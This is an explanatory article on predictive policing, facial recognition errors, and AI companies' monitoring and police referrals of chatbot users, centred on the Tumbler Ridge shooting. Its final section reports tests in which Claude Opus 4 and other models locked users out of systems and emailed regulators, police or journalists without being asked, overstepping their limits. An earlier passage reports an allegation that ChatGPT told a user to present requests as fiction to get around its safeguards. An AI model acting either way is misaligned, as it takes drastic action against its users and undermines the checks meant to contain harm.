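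The National Research Council's committee distinguished capability from intent for a similar reason. Buying dangerous material or training with weapons is evidence of what someone can do, while evidence of intent often comes from whom they talk to and what they read. The committee feared that suspecting people for this would lead towards guilt by association and thought crime. In 2008 it found no scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from behaviour or bodily signs. Later research may have improved on that, but people would still have difficulty checking a superintelligence's forecasts, because once the police have stopped someone, nobody can observe whether he would have attacked.

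### Attackers who know about the system

The September 11 hijackers used their real names for driving licences and bank accounts, and several shared addresses and phone numbers. Jonas and Harper describe them as hiding in plain sight. Attackers who expect software to examine such records would be more careful, so a tool that performs well on past cases may do worse on future ones.

If plotters' caution cut the tool's sensitivity from 99% to 50%, it would miss 150 of the 300 plotters instead of three, and the share of flagged people who were plotters would fall to about one in 2,000. The tool would mainly catch careless or impulsive plotters, and a well-organised group would be more likely to escape. A government could try to keep its methods secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the error rates.

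Evasion also makes an attack harder to carry out. The National Research Council's committee noted that terrorists who have to abandon familiar methods for unproven ones are at a significant disadvantage. Someone who avoids phones and ordinary suppliers may need more time, more help or a riskier plan, and each gives the people around him another chance to notice something. A count of successful flags would not include these benefits. But innocent people who resemble plotters have no reason to change their behaviour, so the tool would go on flagging about 300,000 of them a year.

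## How well have predictive policing and facial recognition worked?

Terrorist plots are so rare that it is hard to measure how accurately software predicts them. Burglaries and shootings are more common, and police have used software to forecast them for more than a decade. Police have also used facial recognition for long enough to leave a record of arrests and mistakes.

### Forecasting where crime will happen

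Place-based software divides a city into small boxes and estimates how likely a crime is in each. The best-known product, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), borrowed its method from seismology. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* as

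*λ* = *μ* + Σ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

Here *μ* is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. The sum is over the earlier crimes in the box, which happened at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime sets off *θ* more on average, and *ω* is how quickly that effect fades.

Suppose that a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, that *θ* is 0.2, and that *ω* is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the rate is 0.038, nearly double. A month later, the extra risk is almost gone. The software calculates this for every box and prints a map of the 20 with the highest rates.

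Mohler and colleagues tested the method in three divisions of the Los Angeles police on 510 days between 2011 and 2013. Every day, the software and a crime analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, for every shift. The officers then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They could decide what to do in the boxes, but their commanders encouraged them to spend any spare time there.

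The software was better than the analysts at choosing boxes. In the Southwest division, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's, with each map measured on days when officers were not using it. Boxes chosen at random would have contained 1%. The software also did better than an analyst in two districts of Kent, in England. But even in its best district, more than 90% of the crimes happened outside its boxes.

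It is less clear how much crime the forecasts prevented. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols using the software's maps cut crime by an average of 7.4%. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such trials, gives this as the reduction per thousand minutes of patrol. The analysts' maps had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant. These estimates come from relating crime to the time officers spent in the boxes. Simple crime counts differed much less between days with the software's maps and days with the analyst's. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 days with the software's maps and 347 on its 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's. Some of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, so an independent repeat of the trial would be very useful.

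The closest thing to one took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, with a different model. The research organisation RAND reported the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). For each 400-foot square, the police used past crimes, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the time of year to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the next month. Their maps marked squares with a 40–60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. Three districts used these maps, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for extra patrols, so the trial tested what the forecasts added.

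RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. The trial covered only six districts for seven months, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two of the districts, which shared a commander, had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. That commander had used two-officer cars that took no routine calls, under a dedicated sergeant, so the patrols, rather than the forecasts, may explain the difference. Both the extra effort and the difference in crime then declined.

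Forecasts add little partly because the places with the most crime don't change much. Shreveport's police ran their model only once a month because the results were stable. In Los Angeles's Southwest division, 62% of the boxes the software marked were still on the map 30 days later. An officer who has worked in a district for years probably knows most of these places already.

### Plainfield's 23,631 forecasts

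The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there over ten months of 2018. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift.

That percentage makes the software look worse than it was. The software issued about 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield had about 1.1 crimes a day of the types it covered. Even if it had predicted every crime, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been right. A fairer measure is the share of crimes it predicted, which The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts at 34 out of 336, or 10%. The reporters considered this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It is still a poor result for a police chief, because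 officers would have had to visit nearly 700 boxes for each crime the software predicted.

Plainfield's police say they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. The comparison is therefore a fair test of accuracy, since patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes, but it can't show whether patrols would have prevented any. Many victims never call the police, so some forecasts may have correctly predicted crimes that went unreported.

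Geolitica did not respond to The Markup. It had earlier warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software. The company closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, says it did not buy the forecasting code.

### Chicago's list of people

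Other software forecasts who will be involved in crime. Chicago's police tried this in 2013 with the Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to reduce gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the first version scored people only on how often the police had arrested them with someone who later became a murder victim, and how often with someone who had such a link. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Its formula was quadratic, so each extra link raised the score by more than the one before.

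The model therefore estimated people's risk of being killed rather than their risk of killing someone. After police staff reviewed the scores, 426 people went on the list. Three of them (0.7%) were murdered within a year, over 200 times the rate among Chicagoans without a criminal record. But the city had 405 murders that year, so more than 99% of the victims were not on the list.

Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with others who had similar arrest records and links. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. This isn't surprising, because the police did little to protect them. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do, and more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at management meetings didn't mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to make more contact with the people on it.

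The list's one clear effect was that people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine arrests, against five in the comparison group, and the published error margins range from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, though it was a tool for finding likely victims. This may have solved some shootings, but it may also have made officers suspect people whose names they already had, which is a form of automation bias.

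The Chicago police replied that this was an early version that had since "evolved greatly", and that the program used no data on race, according to Fortune (2016). The model's developers claimed that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If so, the forecasts had become much better, since 6.8% of the pilot group were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. Even without data on race, the list was about 77% Black, in a city where about a third of residents were. The model learned from arrest records, which reflected where the police had been making arrests as well as who was committing crimes.

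### How patrols can justify more patrols

Some crimes enter police records only because an officer was there to see them. Software that learns from those records may send officers back to the same places, where they will find more crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in 2016 by running PredPol's algorithm on simulated policing of drug crime in Oakland, California.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of drug dealing. The city has ten patrols, and each finds ten offences a month wherever it goes. By chance, last month's records show 60 offences in North and 40 in South.

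If the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and find 60 offences, while four go to South and find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80. North appears to have 60% of the crime again, and it will appear to have 60% however many years the police collect data. If the software sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, the error grows:

| After | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
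|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 month | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 3 months | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 12 months | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and colleagues model the problem using an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. The police draw a ball, patrol that district, and add another ball of the same colour if they find a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, nearly all the balls are eventually its colour, so it receives nearly all the patrols.

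The remedy is to give less weight to crimes found where the police were more likely to be looking. In the example, dividing each district's offences by its patrols gives ten per patrol in both, so the false difference disappears. The correction only works if South has some patrols, because nobody can estimate the crime rate of a place that no officer visits.

The feedback loop describes drug crime better than burglary, as PredPol's defenders can point out, because householders report burglaries whether or not a patrol was nearby. The Los Angeles trial covered only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. However, The Markup cites US government figures showing that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report a crime, which would direct more patrols to their neighbourhoods even without a loop. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021)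 examined forecasts for 38 police forces and found that they fell disproportionately on such neighbourhoods.

There is less evidence that the loop has had its full effect in practice. In the 11 forces that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, as Plainfield's did. The loop is more dangerous where police follow the software's recommendations, which they will do more often if the software improves.

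### What a face match depends on

Face matching works better than crime forecasting, mainly because it only has to determine whether two images show the same person. Its errors depend partly on how similar two images must be for the system to report a match.

Police chiefs in Britain raised the match threshold for facial recognition searches of the national police database to reduce racial bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, The Guardian reported in December 2025. The chiefs reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. Some of those leads would have pointed to the right person and others to innocent people, but the drop alone doesn't show how many of each were lost.

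The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. In the Home Office's worst case for live cameras, a watchlist of 10,000 faces produces one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, or about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a single search of a database of 60 million photographs would produce one false match on average, and any match would be false if the offender weren't in the database.

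The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition. In 2018 the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. NEC, the Japanese company whose software London's Metropolitan Police uses, has since reported an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's test with 12 million people. These tests mostly use good photographs, such as police mugshots. A frame from a shop's security camera, taken from above in poor light, is much harder to match.

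In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another in some demographic groups than in others. False matches were generally most common for African and East Asian faces and for women. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs are part of the cause. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller differences between groups.

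British police have used facial recognition software that produces false matches more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used to search the national police database and reported in December 2025 that, at a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

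### The record of London's live cameras

The Metropolitan Police's live cameras make far fewer mistakes. Only ten of their 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025 were false. The police made 962 arrests, so more than half of the true alerts did not lead to one. Some of those alerts were for people whom officers stopped only to check that they were complying with court conditions.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were Black, and less than once in 2,000 times if a quarter were. This is worrying, though ten cases are too few to establish how large the racial difference in error rates is. Any passer-by's absolute risk of being wrongly flagged was tiny.

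None of this shows how much crime the cameras prevent. The Metropolitan Police credits permanent cameras in Croydon, in south London, with more than 100 arrests and a fall in local crime of at least 10%. Testing whether the cameras caused that fall would require comparing Croydon with similar places that had none. Ideally, the places that get cameras would be chosen at random, as the days were in Los Angeles.

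### The arrest of Robert Williams

The worst facial recognition errors usually involve a poor image, a large database and a police officer who trusts the result. In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security contractor later watched a recording of the theft and gave the police a copy.

In March 2019 an examiner with the Michigan State Police searched the state's database of 49 million photographs for a match to a dim, grainy video frame of a man in a baseball cap. At the error rate calculated above, even a clear image would produce a false match in more than half of such searches. The software's candidates included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The examiner sent the police a report with Williams's picture and warned them in capital letters that the report was not a positive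 identification and did not give them grounds for an arrest.

A detective was supposed to look for independent evidence. He showed the security contractor a set of six photographs that included the licence photograph, and she picked Williams. She had never seen the thief in person, only on the recording that the software had used. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man on that recording, so someone comparing the photographs with it was likely to choose him too. The police treated her answer as a second piece of evidence, and a magistrate approved a warrant.

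Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the video frame from the shop, he held it next to his face and told them it wasn't him. One detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, but they did not release him until that evening. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

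The software made the first mistake, but at least three people could have corrected it, probably just by checking where Williams had been on the day of the theft. Neither a written warning nor a human reviewer prevented the arrest. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. This is a better safeguard than telling officers to be careful, because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face.

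### Face matching on immigration agents' phones

US immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to match faces in the street since 2025. An agent photographs someone, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken at the border, to find the person's name, nationality and immigration record. According to internal documents published by the news site 404 Media, the collection holds about 200 million images, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the new photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. Illinois claimed in a lawsuit in January 2026 that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

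At one false match per 60 million comparisons, a search of all 200 million images would wrongly return about three strangers. The app therefore needs a much stricter threshold than London's cameras, which will probably make it miss more true matches. There seem to be no published counts of true and false matches from the street, but at least one error is confirmed. An agent testified in an Oregon case that he scanned the same handcuffed woman twice and the app returned two different names.

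A British officer who receives an alert is supposed to treat it as a reason to look more closely. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says US officials told the committee that they regard a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an agent may ignore evidence of citizenship such as a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, automation bias is official policy rather than an individual officer's mistake. The Department of Homeland Security says its use of the app is lawful.

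### Britain's expansion

Britain is expanding police use of facial recognition and other AI. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) describes the reforms that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced on 26 January. The police will have access to 50 vans with live facial recognition, up from 10. A national centre called Police.AI will build and test AI models for the police, and the government will spend £115 million over three years on finding, testing and spreading such tools. Another £26 million will go to a national facial recognition system, and £11.6 million to live facial recognition.

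Most of the promised benefit comes from faster paperwork. The Home Office says AI could save six million police hours a year by transcribing and translating documents, preparing case files and going through camera footage. These uses can also go wrong, for example if a mistranslation ends up in a case file, but officers can check a transcript against the recording.

If police used the extra vans to scan five times as many faces as London did, with the same error rate, they would get about 50 false alerts a year instead of ten. Mistakes in the watchlists could cause more trouble than mistakes in matching faces. The campaign group Liberty says that police have wrongly put children on watchlists. A better algorithm would only find those children more reliably. Liberty also objected that the government announced the expansion while it was still consulting the public on a legal framework for the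 technology.

Mahmood has described a wider ambition. She told the former prime minister Tony Blair that, as justice secretary, she had wanted to use AI to do what Jeremy Bentham tried to do with his panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". The panopticon was a prison design in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate. She was talking about part of the criminal justice system rather than the whole population, but facial recognition vans in shopping streets scan everyone who passes.

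The security think tank RUSI welcomed the programme in February. Its *Police.AI* (2026) calls the results of London's pilots impressive and says the public received them very well, partly because of the police's own publicity. It also warns that cost-effective results will require more than a new name. The Home Office expected Police.AI to be running by the spring and to keep a register of the AI tools that forces use and the steps they took to make sure each was reliable. If forces have to report real error rates, outsiders could make the kind of comparison that reporters had to put together themselves for Plainfield.

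In July, Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported that UK police forces intend to share far more data with each other. They are also developing AI tools with the American data company Palantir that would let investigators analyse the contents of people's phones.

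## What happens when AI companies watch their own users for violence?

Police usually need a warrant, an informant or a worried relative to learn what a suspect has been thinking. A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, and some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, searches these conversations for signs of planned violence and sometimes contacts the police. In one case, it decided not to contact them about a user who later killed eight people.

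### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors its users for violence. Software checks what users write and how they behave. It uses classifiers, language models that analyze conversations, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review.

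Most bans for violence are not reported to anyone but the user. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

A banned user can appeal. Referring a user to the police can do far more harm, but company employees make that decision without a judge and usually without the user's knowledge.

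### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The software flagged her account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). People now suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

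OpenAI banned the account, but managers decided not to alert Canadian police about the violent ChatGPT logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that a spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, while another executive, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

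Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were hurt. The public learned of the ban later that month from reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

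In a 26 February letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) says the company found the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. She adds that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. OpenAI said this knowing that an attack had followed. To judge the new criteria, one would also need to know how many people would be referred under them who never hurt anyone.

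According to the letter, the work on the criteria dates to "several months ago", so the change seems to have begun before the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold can recheck accounts it has already banned against the new one. That might have led a reviewer to look at Van Rootselaar's account again in time, but the letter doesn't mention any such review. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that "words can never be enough" (Fortune, 2026).

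### What a referral might have changed

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited several times over her mental health and sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). Another Global News article (2026) reported that the police had seized guns from the family home a couple of years before the attack, but returned them after a successful court petition. A retired officer quoted in CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026) thinks poor handling of seizures and court deadlines could have led to the guns' return.

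A warning from OpenAI would therefore have reached people who had other reasons to worry. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the police visits, and the police didn't know about the conversations. The visits and conversations together were stronger evidence than either alone, though perhaps not by much if both were signs of the same mental illness. Officers could have gone back to the house, talked to her mother and checked what guns were there.

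Police might still have failed to prevent the killings. They had once seized guns, but said that these included neither of the two they believed she had used. CTV News reported that officers searching the house found the shotgun used in the killings there, along with other firearms, but did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from. If she obtained that gun after June 2025, a search that summer would have missed it. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, so officers would have had to stay alert for eight months without knowing the target.

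A referral would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack, but nobody can say how good a chance. More evidence will come on 8 December, when most of the conversations in the court filings are due to enter the public record. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release on 3 December and allowed redactions mainly for instructions on making weapons.

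OpenAI had asked her to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. Before that, British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company had refused to show them to the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order to give documents to the province's privacy commissioner, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). There can be good reasons for keeping even a killer's messages private. But without the messages, outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable given the information the staff had.

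### About two referrals a day

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two a day worldwide, far fewer than the thousands of tips the FBI alone receives. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users, so it referred roughly one in six million users.

About five in every 100,000 people worldwide are murdered each year. If ChatGPT's users killed at that rate, they would commit about 15,000 murders in three months. Most murderers probably never discuss their plans with a chatbot, but this rough comparison suggests that referrals reach only a tiny share of the dangerous people who use one.

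OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It hasn't published how many led to an arrest, how many concerned harmless people, or how many attackers its software missed. Rijo points out that it also gave no total from an earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI promises its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, but hasn't said which figures it will contain.

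One of the two cases OpenAI cites shows how hard it can be to tell whether a referral succeeded. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or jailed a man for something he would never have done. The missing replies could show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or was helping him write a story.

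OpenAI reports suspected child abuse far more often than violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of violence referrals. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The material itself is illegal, and software can often recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint. But describing a shooting usually isn't a crime, so a reviewer has to guess what the user intends to do.

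The same page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts over those six months, along with 28 emergency requests. In the next three months, OpenAI volunteered information about possible violence more times than governments had requested content in the previous six months. For this kind of data, the company's own judgement may now matter more than the legal process for obtaining it.

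### Where the threshold should be

Whether 200 referrals are too few depends on what a referral achieves. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, and *r* the chance that a referral would prevent it. Let *L* be the harm an attack does, and *H* the harm a referral does to someone who would never have attacked. A referral does more good than harm, on average, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

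Suppose referring a would-be attacker to the police prevents the attack one time in ten, and an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral. OpenAI should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1 in 1,000. An "imminent and credible" risk sounds like a much higher chance, so on these invented numbers OpenAI should refer many more people. But about 999 in 1,000 of the users just above the new threshold would be harmless.

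*H* also varies from country to country, and OpenAI sends reports across borders. A referral might lead to a conversation with a patient officer in one country and to weeks in jail or worse in another. If the police do nothing with a warning, *r* is close to zero and a referral can only do harm. To set its threshold sensibly, a company would have to find out what happened to the people it had already referred.

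### The therapist's duty and the lawsuits

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

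Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims first sued in April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they claim that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". British Columbia and the local school district sued in September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes eight counts and demands for damages and changes to ChatGPT. The province argues that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from reporting, because the company had a name, an email address and a rough location for both accounts, and its privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

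The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) cites a magazine report that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. If true, this would help the plaintiffs, because courts are more willing to impose a duty on someone who helped create a danger than on a bystander.

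By November OpenAI faced 41 suits and asked the court to dismiss them. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company's main reply to the *Tarasoff* argument is that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), OpenAI argues in the filing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside the law on defective products. OpenAI also says that Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, starting in November 2025.

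OpenAI also wants British Columbia's courts to hear the cases. According to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), it told the American court that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that much of the evidence on what caused the attack is there too. The choice of court could affect the outcome, because Canadian law is less clear than California's on whether there is a duty to warn of planned violence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a defendant's plan to kill, but did not rule that he had to. Judge Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request on 17 December.

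The comparison with therapists looks like a weak part of the plaintiffs' case. A therapist chooses to treat a patient and can ask questions over many sessions, while OpenAI's reviewers read transcripts written by a stranger. California has also narrowed the *Tarasoff* rule by statute, so that therapists are liable only if the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, even a therapist might not have been liable. But OpenAI differs from an ordinary bystander because its employees had read the messages and some reportedly wanted to call the police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in response to claims over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

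A legal duty to report threats would change what companies do, and not always for the better. If it applied only to threats that employees had read, a company could reduce its liability by reading fewer conversations. If it also covered threats that the company should have noticed, every chatbot provider would have a reason to monitor users more closely. In both cases, missing an attacker could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, while reporting a harmless user by mistake would probably cost it nothing, so companies would report too many people unless the law also gave them a reason to be careful.

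### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada may settle part of this by statute. Bill C-34, which had not become law by late September, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis intervention protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so a great deal depends on the details. (A separate lawful-access bill deals with what the police can demand from companies.)

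Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, expects the bill to pass and thinks it would make cases like the one over Tumbler Ridge easier to argue in court, because it would establish legal responsibilities for AI companies. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to the Criminal Code as well, but Diab thinks existing offences together with the bill would be enough.

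According to the law firm Osler, the bill would cover only chatbots that communicate over the internet, are publicly accessible in Canada and hold human-like conversations that their developers have not fully scripted. A chatbot must also be "capable of" simulating a lasting human-like relationship, even if it was not designed to. ChatGPT and Claude probably qualify, and a language-tutoring chatbot that remembers its students might. Regulations would set a minimum number of users, but the government could designate a smaller service that posed a significant risk.

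### People who only want to talk

Someone with violent thoughts may be looking for a reason not to act on them. If he expects a chatbot to report him, he may say nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can talk him out of it. Therapists raised the same objection to *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5%. He suggested that some patients avoided treatment and some therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a rare outcome, and states that adopted the rules may have differed in other ways, but it shows that lost trust could do more harm than the warnings prevent.

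Less may be lost if people stop confiding in ChatGPT than if they stop confiding in a therapist. A therapist can help a patient for years, whereas the benefit of confiding in ChatGPT is much less certain, and in the worst cases it may encourage the violence. But chatbots are free, available at any hour and used by far more people, many of whom have no therapist, so more people could be deterred from seeking help. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would keep quiet if they knew about referrals.

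OpenAI has tried to limit this effect with suicidal users. It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Human reviewers could report users who threatened other people, according to Gizmodo. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because some attackers, including Van Rootselaar, are also suicidal.

AI companies can also respond without calling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A parent often knows whether a threat is serious, and telling one is less drastic than telling the police. But telling a parent would not always be safe. Van Rootselaar's mother was one of her victims. OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end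 a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence. That stops the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but it may also cut off a person who was calming down.

### Leaving for another model

Users who dislike OpenAI's monitoring may find other large companies similar. Meta says in the rules for its social networks that it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury. Both policies let the company decide. No other large chatbot provider seems to have published a count of violence referrals.

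A cautious attacker can instead run an open model on his own computer. Bill C-34 would not seem to cover this either, since it applies only to systems that communicate over the internet. Suppose a company's monitoring recognises 80% of the attackers who use its chatbot. If half of the attackers move to a private model, the company can find at most 40% of the original group. The number of false alarms would hardly fall, since harmless users have less reason to leave.

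Van Rootselaar, however, opened another OpenAI account after the company banned her for what she had written about violence. This is only one case, but it fits the history of terrorist plots, many of which failed because the plotters were careless about whom they told. Monitoring can keep catching such people as long as popular chatbots are better or more convenient than private ones.

### When the model makes the report

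In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, contacted the authorities without being asked. The testers invented situations in which a user did something seriously wrong, such as faking safety data from a drug trial. They gave the model email tools and told it to take initiative or act boldly. In some runs it locked the user out of computer systems or emailed regulators, the police or journalists. Anthropic said earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

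The setting was artificial, since an ordinary chatbot can't send emails and isn't usually told to act boldly. But companies now give AI agents such tools and the freedom to use them. The software developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench soon afterwards and found that models from several other companies would also report wrongdoing.

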